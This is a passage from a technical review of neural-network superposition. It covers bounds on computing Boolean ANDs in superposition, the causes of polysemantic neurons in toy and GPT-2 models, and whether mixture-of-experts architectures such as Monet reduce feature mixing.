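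The bit count includes the order of the outputs because later layers depend on which direction represents which feature. A network that computed the right ANDs but put them in the wrong places would be useless to those layers. Adler and Shavit also treat the unordered case. The network still needs on the order of $m'$ bits if the list contains at most half of all possible pairs and the network makes few enough errors. Without the logarithmic factor from the ordered case, the ceiling on $m'$ is of order $n^2$.

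### A construction close to the ceiling

Adler and Shavit also build networks that nearly reach this limit. They assign each feature a small random set of about $\log m$ neurons, and when the feature is active it adds 1 to each of them. To read the feature back, the network averages those neurons. The average is at least 1 if the feature is active and only about $1/\log m$ if it is inactive, due to the few neurons it shares with active features. A threshold at 1/2 separates the two cases.

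For a permutation, the network reads every feature, reorders the readings, and writes them back onto the neurons with the same code. These are three linear steps, so their matrices can be multiplied together in advance into one $n\times n$ matrix. The noise left after this step explains why computing is harder than storing:

- An active feature switches on about $\log m$ neurons, each of which belongs to the sets of about $(m\log m)/n$ features.
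- So about $m(\log m)^2/n$ inactive features get a false reading of about $1/\log m$.
- Writing them back spreads each false reading over $\log m$ of the $n$ neurons.

Multiplying these together gives an average noise per neuron of about

$$\frac{m(\log m)^2}{n^2}.$$

Small errors in reading individual features are harmless when a layer only stores the features, but they add up when the layer writes all $m$ readings back into the same few neurons. To keep this noise below 1/4, the number of neurons $n$ has to be of order $\sqrt m\,\log m$. A few more steps with a bias and a ReLU then turn the small values into exact zeros, so the errors don't accumulate from one layer to the next.

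For ANDs, the basic technique assigns each output a random set of neurons and sends both of its inputs to that set. With a bias of −1, those neurons receive $1+1-1=1$ when both inputs are active and 0 or −1 otherwise, so the ReLU's output is positive only when both are active. This works badly for an input that appears in many outputs, because it would disturb too many neurons. Adler and Shavit therefore handle inputs that appear in more than $m'^{1/4}$ outputs separately, giving each one a single reusable set of neurons. The complete network computes any list of $m'$ ANDs exactly with on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, within a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$ of the lower bound.

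The main weakness of the basic result is that it allows only two active features at a time. Adler and Shavit extend it to $s$ active features, but this multiplies the width by an extra factor of order $s2^s\log m$. With ten active features, $s2^s$ is 10,240.

### Random neurons that fire on two inputs

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) start from a different task, which is to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ Boolean features. The obvious network uses one neuron per pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ equals the AND of $x_1$ and $x_2$. With 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

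Their alternative connects each neuron to a random selection of inputs, all with weight 1, and gives it a bias of −1. The neuron therefore fires whenever any two or more of its inputs are active. A single neuron's output is only weak evidence about any particular pair, but many neurons are connected to both A and B, and averaging their outputs gives a good estimate of "A and B".

For example, take 40,000 neurons and let each one connect to each input with probability 1/20. About 100 neurons are then connected to both A and B. If four features are active, the average reading over this group depends on which four they are:

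| Active features | Output of a neuron connected to A and B | Expected reading |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and two others | 1, plus the number of the others it is connected to | 1.10 |
| A and three others | the number of the others it is connected to | 0.15 |
| Four others | one less than the number it is connected to, if that is at least two | 0.01 |

The correct answers are 1, 0 and 0, so the errors are small. They come from other active features that share neurons with the pair, which is why the method needs sparse inputs. The values in the table don't depend on the total number of features. Adding features only adds pairs, which makes it more likely that one of them gets an unlucky group of neurons. Guarding against that requires a width that grows like a power of $\log m$. If the input features are themselves in superposition, Hänni and colleagues need a width of about $\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic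 factors.

These logarithmic factors can be enormous. When each input has its own dimension, the proof uses a width of order $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Shi and colleagues calculate that $(\log_2 m)^8$ is about 25 billion for a million features. With an error of 0.1 and a constant of 1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as a network with one neuron per pair. Smaller networks may well work, as the example suggests, but the theorem doesn't give a usable estimate of their size.

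A layer that makes all $m(m-1)/2$ ANDs readable with so few neurons does not break the $n^2/\log n$ ceiling. Computing every pair is a single task, and specifying a task from a family of one takes zero bits, so the counting argument sets no limit on it. As Shi and colleagues stress, a fair comparison also has to include the readouts. Each AND needs its own list of readout weights, and these encode which ANDs a later layer uses and what it does with them. If the later layer also has $n$ neurons, it has only about $n^2$ weights to encode this, and the ceiling applies again.

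*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a layer must be for its stored features to support all the pairwise ANDs, if a separate threshold unit reads each AND from the layer. For random directions, the width is of order $s\log m$, where $m$ is the number of features and $s$ is the number active. The paper also gives the constants, which depend on how strictly one counts errors and whether the thresholds are optimized. With a million features and 50 active, the formulas give a width of about 9,300 to 14,200 dimensions for roughly 500 billion ANDs. This width covers only the stored code, and using all the ANDs would still take roughly 500 billion threshold units.

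Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases makes every pairwise AND readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that freezing the first layer of a toy model at random values still led to a similar pattern of readout weights. Reading "A and B" from a layer with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, since an untrained layer might pass the same test. For questions about capability, "computing" a feature should mean that later layers depend on it.

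### Correcting errors between layers

A single layer can tolerate small reading errors, but in a deep network each layer computes with the outputs of earlier ones. If each AND layer reads slightly wrong inputs and produces slightly worse outputs, the error can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues also show that later layers need more than a plane separating a feature's "on" cases from its "off" cases. If the two can come arbitrarily close together, some pairs of features have an AND that no further layer can make separable.

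The solution is to put an error-correction layer after each AND layer. This layer reads every feature and writes it onto a random set of neurons with random signs, so that each neuron would hold a whole number if there were no noise. It then rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from a few ReLUs. If the noise on every neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes all of it. Some error remains because the new sets of neurons overlap and three or more active features occasionally share a neuron, but this error doesn't depend on how noisy the input was.

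The requirement that the noise stay below 1/3 determines how many features the network can handle. For a fixed $s$, each neuron collects readings from about $m/\sqrt n$ features. Each reading is wrong by about $1/\sqrt n$, with a random sign, so the total noise on a neuron is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt n}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{m}{n^{3/2}}}.$$

This stays small as long as $m$ is somewhat below $n^{3/2}$. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a network of width $n$ can emulate a sparse Boolean circuit of width about $n^{3/2}$, using twice as many layers as the circuit. The emulation works on all but a negligible share of inputs, provided at most $s$ features are active at any layer of the circuit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 neurons could emulate a circuit a million wide.

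This result rests on a proof sketch, and parts of the supporting appendix are still notes. The error-correction step has a more detailed argument than the theorem about deep circuits. The general claim that networks can compute more features than they have neurons doesn't depend on the sketch, because Adler and Shavit prove a better rate for their tasks. But the sketched result would cover many active features with only a moderate increase in width. Its width grows with $s^2$, which is 100 for ten active features, while the corresponding factor in Adler and Shavit's construction is 10,240.

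Researchers disagree about why the two rates differ. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links Adler and Shavit's nearly quadratic rate to thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues reply in effect that thresholding can't be the whole explanation, because it makes any reading with an error below 1/2 exact. They point to differences in the tasks, the sparsity assumptions and the share of inputs on which the network must be right.

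### A polynomial saving in width

These results help the view that superposition is necessary for capability in one respect. A network can compute many more features than it has neurons, exactly and through any number of layers, so the "larger network" that superposition simulates can do real work. But the gain is limited. For the families Adler and Shavit study, a layer of $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n/\log n$ features per neuron. For wide layers this is still a large number, but it is a polynomial factor in width, far below what the exponential storage results might suggest. (Turning such a factor into the width multiple for a real model requires numbers that the theorems don't provide.)

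The ceiling is also about families of tasks, not individual ones. An architecture that can perform every task in a family needs many bits for almost all of them, but particular tasks may need far fewer. For example, one short rule is enough to specify the AND of each feature with its neighbour in a list, however long the list is. A trained language model computes one function, and if that function has a lot of regular structure, the model might compute more features than the ceiling allows for arbitrary tasks. Adler and Shavit suggest that their bound could be extended to language models by showing that training on differently shuffled versions of a text produces sufficiently different functions, but they don't prove that it does.

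The constructions show only that suitable weights exist. They use Boolean features, strong sparsity and specially designed random codes. Whether training finds anything similar is an empirical question.

The lower bound is fundamentally a bound on parameters. The square root appears only because a dense layer with $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights. Computing a million ANDs of pairs drawn from a million features without superposition takes a million neurons, each with two nonzero weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1. Tasks differ only in which two inputs each neuron uses, and recording those inputs takes about 20 bits per weight, or 40 million bits in total. Any architecture that can compute every ordered list of a million such ANDs needs about 39 million bits, so the network without superposition is almost as compact as possible.

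Adler and Shavit's construction for the same task, with its unknown constants set to 1 and logarithms taken to base 2, would have about 20,000 neurons and 400 million parameters. It uses one-fiftieth as many neurons as the very wide, sparse network but 200 times as many nonzero weights. For tasks like this, superposition reduces width without reducing the information the weights must contain, and a very wide network with few nonzero parameters is a serious alternative. However, ordinary dense hardware would store the wide layer as a matrix of a trillion weights, all but two million of them zero.

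## The case that much of the mixing is an accident of training

A neuron that responds to both dogs and airplanes could have come about in two ways. In necessary polysemanticity, the case that Scherlis and colleagues analysed, the layer has fewer neurons than useful features, so some features have to share. In incidental polysemanticity, the layer has plenty of neurons, but training happened to put both features on the same one. The neuron's responses look the same in both cases, but necessary mixing goes away only if the layer gains neurons or loses features, while a different training run might be enough to remove incidental mixing.

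### How two features end up on one neuron

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show that incidental polysemanticity can occur, at least in a toy model. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, has the derivation. As in their work, $n$ is the number of features and $m$ is the number of neurons.

The model is a close relative of the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with three changes. It has at least as many neurons as features, it has no biases, and its loss includes an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the hidden activations. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the loss is

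$$L=\sum_i\Big[(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2+\lambda\lVert w_i\rVert_1\Big].$$

As in the earlier toy models, the first two terms reward representing features and penalize interference. The L1 penalty favours features that use a single neuron.

One good solution gives every feature its own neuron. Two features can also share a neuron, with a weight of 1 for one and −1 for the other. Because the two never appear together and the output ReLU removes the negative readings, both arrangements have the same loss. The path training takes determines which one the model learns.

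At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Training pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty pushes all of them down at the same constant rate. Ignoring interference and a constant factor, the weight of feature $i$ on neuron $k$ changes in size at the rate

$$\frac{d|w_{ik}|}{dt}=(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,|w_{ik}|-\lambda.$$

Weights larger than $\lambda/(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)$ grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero. As the direction approaches length 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more weights. It soon settles near $\lVert w_i\rVert^2/\lVert w_i\rVert_1$, an average of the surviving weights that counts larger ones more heavily. If two weights are left, at 0.72 and 0.69, the threshold is about 0.705, so the first grows and the second shrinks to zero. Lecomte and colleagues call this a winner-take-all dynamic. The number of surviving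 weights falls roughly as $1/(\lambda t)^2$ with training time $t$, until one is left at around $t=1/\lambda$. A weaker penalty therefore slows the process, but it still leaves only one weight.

The neuron that comes to represent a feature is usually the one that happened to have the largest weight for it at initialization. Each feature settles on a neuron almost independently of the others, because random directions barely overlap and features interfere little at first. Interference becomes important only when two features have settled on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false reading of the other, and training drives at least one of the weights to zero. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the false readings, so training leaves both features on the neuron.

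### Counting the collisions

By symmetry, the chance that two given features start out with their largest weights on the same neuron is $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12\;\approx\;\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted trend, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The table gives the formula's values for 256 features, with the last row extrapolating beyond the experiments.

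| Neurons | Neurons per feature | Expected polysemantic neurons | Chance that a given feature shares its neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 16 | 12% |
| 4,096 | 16 | 4 | 3% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 1 | 0.8% |

(The formula counts pairs, so it is least reliable in the first row, where three or more features often start on the same neuron.)

Reducing the expected number of collisions to one takes about $n^2/4$ neurons for $n$ features, which is 25 million neurons for 10,000 features and 250 billion for a million. *Incidental polysemanticity* concludes that adding neurons is not a realistic fix.

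That seems too pessimistic for some purposes, because making collisions rare is much easier than eliminating them. A given feature shares its neuron with probability of about $n/(2m)$, so about 5% of features share with ten neurons per feature, and about 1% with fifty, whether there are a thousand features or a million. A 5% rate might be unacceptable to someone who needs a complete list of features for a safety argument, but it would be a large improvement for someone who wants most neurons to be readable. Ten neurons per feature is still a lot of width, though.

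### How much depends on the set-up

The toy model's training data are unusual because no two features ever appear on the same input. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected to this in the comments, predicting that the effect would shrink, probably to zero, if features switched on independently and often enough. Lecomte replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so the winner-take-all dynamic should usually dominate, but agreed that someone should test this.

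Co-occurrence makes sharing worse, since the members of an opposite pair cancel when both are active. Even so, training may not separate a pair that has already formed. To separate, one feature has to develop a weight on a free neuron. A small weight $\varepsilon$ improves the feature's reading by only about $\varepsilon^2$, because the model uses the same weight to write the feature and to read it. The L1 penalty rises by $\lambda\varepsilon$, which is larger when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. So sharing the neuron can remain a local minimum even when separating the features would lower the loss. This calculation doesn't address whether frequent co-occurrence might stop the pair from forming in the first place.

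The L1 penalty is another weak point, because ordinary language models are not usually trained with one. In the toy model, the penalty ties features to neurons. Without it, one could rotate the hidden space freely, as in the 45-degree example, and asking which neuron represents a feature would mean little. Another reader wondered whether the mixed neurons were just a case of rotation. Lecomte answered that every weight in the collision experiments ended at 0 or close to 1 or −1, so each feature did line up with a single neuron. The later paper adds noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. In real networks, activation functions are a more likely source of alignment than an L1 penalty, but the preliminary report leaves open whether they produce the same race.

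If incidental mixing depends on the path of training, then changing the path might remove it. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a neuron that represents two features, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training for a few more steps. Lecomte and colleagues hope that each copy would then take over one of the two features, but they report no test of this. If the winner-take-all competition ran again between the two copies, both features would end up on the same copy about half the time, so one might have to repeat the procedure. Kong and colleagues later tested a related idea, splitting neurons without adding nonzero weights, and reported less entanglement between features on a Boolean task.

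### Equally good models with very different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues provide stronger evidence that training can leave removable mixing behind, because their inputs contain several features at once. They used 512 features, each active on one input in 64, so about eight are active at a time. A fixed random matrix compresses the feature strengths into 64 numbers. They trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover all 512 strengths from those numbers.

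To measure how mixed each neuron was, each feature was activated alone, and the neuron's strongest response was divided by the sum of its responses. A neuron that responds with 1 to one feature and 0.1 to each of two others scores 0.83. A neuron counted as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Models that differed only in their learning rate, the size of each training step, reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and four had nearly monosemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that these solutions lie in separate basins of the loss. They would expect the neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off if a path of equal loss connected the solutions.

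The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak interference, so Jermyn and colleagues steered training towards such neurons by starting every bias near −1. The typical input to a neuron was only about 1/8, so at first no neuron fired and the model couldn't learn. A slow decay then moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire and the model began to learn. The researchers switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final model minimized the ordinary loss. With this method, even models with low learning rates became highly monosemantic, at a comparable loss. It also worked with the GeLU activation function, after some adjustment, and with features whose frequencies followed a power law, as word frequencies do.

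They also tried an L1 penalty on the activations, which made the neurons more monosemantic but gave a slightly higher loss than the negative biases did. In the result of Lecomte and colleagues, by contrast, an L1 penalty helps to cause the mixing. A likely explanation is that the penalty lines features up with neurons in both models, but features can share a neuron without raising the loss only when they never appear together. With eight active features, two features on one neuron will sometimes interfere, so separating them lowers the loss.

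In another of their tasks, the network had to output the absolute value of each feature. This takes two ReLU neurons per feature, so the 512 features needed 1,024 of the network's 2,048 neurons. The more monosemantic models had a *lower* loss on this task, so the mixed models had got stuck in worse solutions. Mixed solutions were also harder to avoid here, because a negative starting bias didn't work reliably without a high learning rate or a slower decay. Jermyn and colleagues think this is because the task takes longer to learn, so a fast decay moves the biases out of the useful range too soon.

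Some of the strongest evidence that mixing is accidental comes from networks with known features and enough neurons. In such a network, the amount of mixing can depend mostly on how training starts and how fast it goes, and removing nearly all of it need not increase the loss.

### Who pays for the width

But these networks already have more neurons than features. The decoder has two neurons per feature and 16 per input dimension. Mixing is easy to remove in networks this wide, but the capability argument for superposition concerns models that can't be this wide.

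Jermyn and colleagues' results at smaller widths fit this reply. With more than 512 neurons, models started with negative biases had a lower loss than those started with biases near zero. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, their loss was slightly higher. With 128 or fewer, the losses were indistinguishable, although the negative biases still produced more monosemantic neurons. So some mixing could be removed without measurably raising the loss, even when neurons were scarce. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively describe polysemanticity as a response to having too few neurons for the task, which is the standard view.

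Improving monosemanticity without hurting performance also requires sparse features. Monosemantic neurons started to disappear when about 16 features were active on an average input, a quarter of the 64 input dimensions. At about 128 active features, almost none were left. Even in the best models, only the hidden layer is free of superposition, and the input still packs 512 features into 64 dimensions.

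A band of highly polysemantic neurons also survived. In the main comparison, every model started with negative biases had exactly 65 neurons with positive biases, and these responded to most features. There were 33 such neurons with 32 input dimensions and 130 with 128. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together compute a nearly linear function that raises the estimate of every feature slightly, in proportion to how strong it appears in the input. This helps because a weak signal might be a real feature, so the best guess is never quite zero. A linear function of 64 inputs needs only about 64 neurons, which explains the size of the band except for the one extra neuron.

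Neither account of polysemanticity explains these neurons. There was no shortage of neurons, since the same models had many others with small weights that contributed little. The mixed neurons also appeared at every learning rate and did something useful, so they were not an accident. Bricken and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a neuron groups two features to improve a language model's predictions. Neither a wider layer nor a luckier training run would remove this kind of mixing.

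To limit the computation that extra width requires, Jermyn and colleagues tried removing most of the connections in a fixed random pattern. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. But a random pattern is about the crudest way to choose connections, so the result is weak evidence about weight-sparse language models, which learn which weights to keep.

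### Telling the two causes apart in a trained model

In a toy model, we can compare the number of neurons with the number of features. We don't know the number of features in a trained language model, so any test there has to be indirect.

One way to test whether two features share a neuron by chance is to retrain the model with a different random seed. If the sharing was chance, it should rarely happen again. In a layer of $m = 4{,}096$ neurons, the collision formula puts a given pair's chance of sharing in the next run at $1/(2m)$, or 1 in 8,192. If a pair shares a neuron in run after run, something other than chance must be the cause. A pair that stops sharing is much weaker evidence that the mixing was an accident of training, because if a layer has to compress 10,000 roughly interchangeable features, which of them overlap is also arbitrary and can change with the seed.

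The available data on seeds come from matching whole neurons rather than pairs of features. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared language models trained from five seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the best correlation found after randomly rotating the layer, and called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed, and about 4% of those in GPT-2 small.

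The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, such as responding to a single letter or to medical text. They tended to have large negative biases and to fire rarely, much like the monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy models. Most of the other neurons' activations looked normally distributed, as one would expect from a sum of many small contributions. So what a typical neuron responds to depends on the seed. Chance collisions would produce this dependence, but so would arbitrary rotations or an arbitrary packing of too many features.

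Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% to 5.7% between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. They also report that setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the non-universal neurons changed them very little. If this is right, about 94% of the neurons hardly matter, mixed or not. That would be surprising, and the result needs replication before anyone uses it to argue that the mixing is disposable.

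Widening the layer should in principle better separate accidental mixing from necessary mixing. Suppose a layer has 10,000 useful features. Necessary mixing should disappear once the layer has 10,000 neurons, one for each feature. The collision formula predicts about 2,500 polysemantic neurons at that width, 1,250 at twice the width and 250 at ten times the width. Mixed neurons that remain beyond 10,000 neurons, and whose number falls in proportion to $1/m$, would point to accidents.

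But a wider language model probably also learns more features. If features and neurons both double, the formula predicts the same share of polysemantic neurons, and if features grow faster than neurons, the share rises. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) reports that neurons in the Pythia family of language models become less monosemantic as the models get larger. This result doesn't rule out accidental collisions, because models of different sizes differ in much more than the width of one layer. A better test would widen a single layer, keep the data fixed, and track a fixed list of features.

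Researchers can study some of this with public training runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new Pythia runs, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The roughly 7,000 checkpoints could also show whether features that end up on one neuron already shared it early in training. *Incidental polysemanticity* asks whether researchers can identify the cause from the trained model alone or need such a history.

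A third approach is to count the features recoverable from a layer. Shi and colleagues point out that finding more features than neurons would be direct evidence of superposition, which labels for individual neurons can't provide. If a layer full of mixed neurons had a reliable count below the number of neurons, that would suggest the mixing came from rotation, useful grouping or accidents of training.

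Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, made a serious attempt at such a count. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate the share $p_i$ of the total activation that belongs to each learned feature. The effective number of features is then

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

and they divide $F$ by the number of neurons to measure superposition. Four features with equal shares give $F=4$, or two features per neuron in a layer of two neurons. In toy models, the measure correlated strongly with the true amount of superposition ($r=0.94$).

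However, $F$ gives little weight to rare features. If the four shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $F$ falls to about 2.6, although the layer still represents four features. A low $F$ therefore doesn't rule out many rare features in superposition. The count also depends on the autoencoder, which can overcount or undercount features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that features that often occur together cause even narrow autoencoders to both split and merge features.

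The effects of dropout show why it helps to count features and mixed neurons separately. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and one explanation of polysemanticity is that networks respond by spreading each feature over several neurons as a backup. But Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduces the effective number of features. Both could be true, because if each feature occupies more neurons, each neuron may carry more features even though the layer holds fewer in total. Dropout would then increase polysemanticity and decrease superposition.

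Any of these tests also needs a sound way to decide whether a neuron is mixed. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that neurons can appear to respond to several concepts when the inputs merely share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" would seem to mix finance and rivers. Even a good measure of mixing does not identify its cause. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found much more mixing in a later layer of an image model than in the layer before it, and attributed this to efficient packing of complex concepts. Its index would presumably give the same scores if the extra mixing had arisen by accident during training.

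The most direct test would be to apply the duplicate-and-retrain procedure to many mixed neurons in a real model, and compare it with a control model that gets the same training and number of extra neurons but starts those neurons from random weights. If the mixing was incidental, the copies should separate the old features, and the loss should fall little or no further than in the control. If neurons were scarce, the copies would probably take on new features and become mixed again. None of the work from 2025 and 2026 described here runs this test, and the share of mixing due to each cause remains unmeasured.

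How much of the mixing is an accident of training depends heavily on the number of useful features. If a layer has ten times as many useful features as neurons, at least nine in ten of them have to share neurons or go unrepresented, however training goes. Better initialization could then change which features share neurons, and perhaps how badly they interfere, but it couldn't give most of them their own neuron. If there are about as many features as neurons, a large part of the mixing could come from features landing on the same neuron by chance, and much of it might be removable without making the model worse.

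## The case that superposition is an effect of dense architectures

Adding neurons is the obvious remedy when a layer has more useful features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition would greatly reduce performance if the number of neurons were fixed, but they argue that the real constraint is the amount of computation. A network that could have many more neurons for the same amount of computation would need superposition less.

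### Paying only for active neurons

Their argument uses an idealized network that spends arithmetic only on active neurons. Suppose one neuron serves ten features, each independently active on 0.1% of inputs. The alternative is ten neurons with one feature each. Over a million inputs, the two compare as follows:

| | One shared neuron | Ten dedicated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron evaluations in a dense layer | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
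| Neuron evaluations if only active neurons cost anything | 9,955 | 10,000 |
| Inputs on which two or more features collide | 45 | 0 |

In a dense layer, the dedicated neurons require ten times as many evaluations as the shared neuron. In the idealized network they require only 0.45% more, and the extra 45 evaluations occur on exactly the inputs where the shared neuron would have confused its features. Sharing does even worse if each feature is spread over several neurons. In Adler and Shavit's construction, for example, an active feature switches on about 20 neurons when there are a million features, and one dedicated neuron could replace those 20. In preliminary comparisons, Elhage and colleagues also found that superposition lowered the loss less per neuron firing than dedicated neurons did, although it approached them asymptotically.

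A real network can't save computation by skipping inactive neurons one by one, because finding out that a neuron is inactive normally takes the same weighted sum as running it. Mixture-of-experts models save some of that computation by skipping whole blocks of neurons, called experts. A router scores the experts on each input, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. The model can then skip neurons for German on French text and neurons for Harry Potter on scientific papers.

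Superposition exploits the gap between how rarely features are active and how often a dense layer runs its neurons. Mixture-of-experts models close part of the same gap, so Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that these models would have less superposition. They also suggested that dense models' existing use of the gap might explain why mixture-of-experts models had not yet improved capabilities as much as hoped. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on one public leaderboard were all mixtures of experts, so superposition presumably leaves a good part of the gap unused.

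### Expert models in miniature

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction with a mixture-of-experts version of the toy autoencoder. Each expert is a small autoencoder with its own weights, and the output is a weighted average of the reconstructions from the experts that run. The data had 100 equally important features. The dense model had 20 dimensions, and the expert models split 20 dimensions among their experts, so all the models had the same number of parameters apart from the router.

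| Model | Dimensions per expert | Experts run per input | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

They measured the number of features represented per dimension, giving more weight to the experts that the router used more. The dense model had the most, and the number fell towards one as the number of experts grew. At one, a model represents no more features than it has dimensions. In a smaller example with 20 features, a dense model with six dimensions represented ten of them, while three experts with two dimensions each represented eight between them. Features still overlapped within an expert, but features in different experts could not interfere because only one expert ran at a time.

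The dense model also had a lower loss however rare the features were. The gap was about 0.03 to 0.08 and narrowed as the number of experts grew. This comparison puts the expert models at a disadvantage, because they used only four or five dimensions on each input, while the dense model used 20. The argument about active neurons concerns models that do the same amount of arithmetic. In another set of experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues held the number of active dimensions fixed while adding experts, and the mean loss fell. So the dense model did better for a given number of total parameters, and the expert models did better for a given amount of arithmetic, as expected from the argument.

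The fall in features per dimension may simply be due to the size of the experts, which shrank from five dimensions to one as their number rose from 4 to 20. A single dimension can keep at most two features apart, one in each direction, while a 20-dimensional space has room for many overlapping directions. Some of the small experts may therefore have had little room for superposition. The experiments with fixed active dimensions avoid this problem because they kept each expert the same size. They also showed less superposition, but used only two or three features.

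In the same experiments, the dense models' phase diagrams had the usual abrupt boundaries. With two or three experts, the transitions were mostly gradual, and one expert tended to specialize in the most important feature. Where each feature was absent on roughly half to 70% of inputs, neighbouring settings gave an irregular mix of dropped, shared and dedicated features, probably because the losses were similar. Elhage and colleagues saw the sharp boundaries as hopeful because they suggest that every model has a regime with no superposition at all. If the boundaries are gradual in expert models, there is less reason for that hope.

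Many experts also kept mixing features. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with ten experts of ten dimensions, on 100 features. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 did not represent a single feature free of superposition. When they initialized the router so that each expert started with its own group of features, the number was still 335.

### Blocks are coarser than features

Chaudhari and colleagues describe a way to turn a dense toy model into a mixture-of-experts model with no superposition. The new model needs a separate expert for every combination of features that can be active together. With 100 features and five active at a time, that is about 75 million experts. A network that could skip individual neurons would need only 100 neurons, one for each feature. Real expert models don't need that many experts, since they can run several at once and group features that tend to occur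 together.

How much they save depends on that grouping. Suppose an expert has 1,000 neurons, each dedicated to a feature active on 0.1% of inputs. If the features are unrelated, at least one of them is active on 63% of inputs, so the expert has to run most of the time to use one or two neurons. If the features all concern organic chemistry and appear only in the 1% of text that discusses it, the expert can stay off for the other 99%, and about 100 of its neurons are active when it runs.

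Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the sparsest routing in *The Expert Strikes Back*, runs about 6% of its experts on each token. If a neuron in such a model were dedicated to a feature active on 0.1% of tokens, it would typically run about 60 times as often as necessary. That still leaves a strong incentive to put other rare features on the same neuron.

Smaller experts waste less, but then the router has more of them to score. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, trained language models whose layers have 768 experts with only eight hidden neurons each, of which 38 run on each token. The dimensions they give imply that scoring the experts takes about 590,000 multiplications per token in each layer. In their own design, running the 38 selected experts takes only about 467,000. So with experts this small, deciding what to run already costs more than running it. (Hardware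 also handles large blocks much better than scattered neurons.)

### Language models built to be readable

*Monet*, by Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), has 262,144 experts in every layer. It builds each expert from two halves, so it doesn't have to store every expert separately. With 512 choices for each half, there are 512 × 512 combinations, and the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. The router scores the halves separately, which also keeps the compute needed for routing low.

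Some of the resulting experts look very specific. One responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another to the same letters in "Bayesian". Deleting the experts that a code-trained version used mainly for Python lowered its success rate by 30.6 percentage points on Python problems and by an average of 1.1 points on problems in five other languages. But each half of an expert belongs to 512 experts, so the neurons in a specific expert may not be specific themselves.

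Monet performed slightly worse than dense models of roughly equal total size. Park and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 100 billion tokens and compared them on eight benchmarks, without giving worked examples in the prompt.

| Dense model | Average score | Better Monet version | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 46.3% | 850 million parameters | 45.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 48.4% | 1.4 billion | 47.8% |
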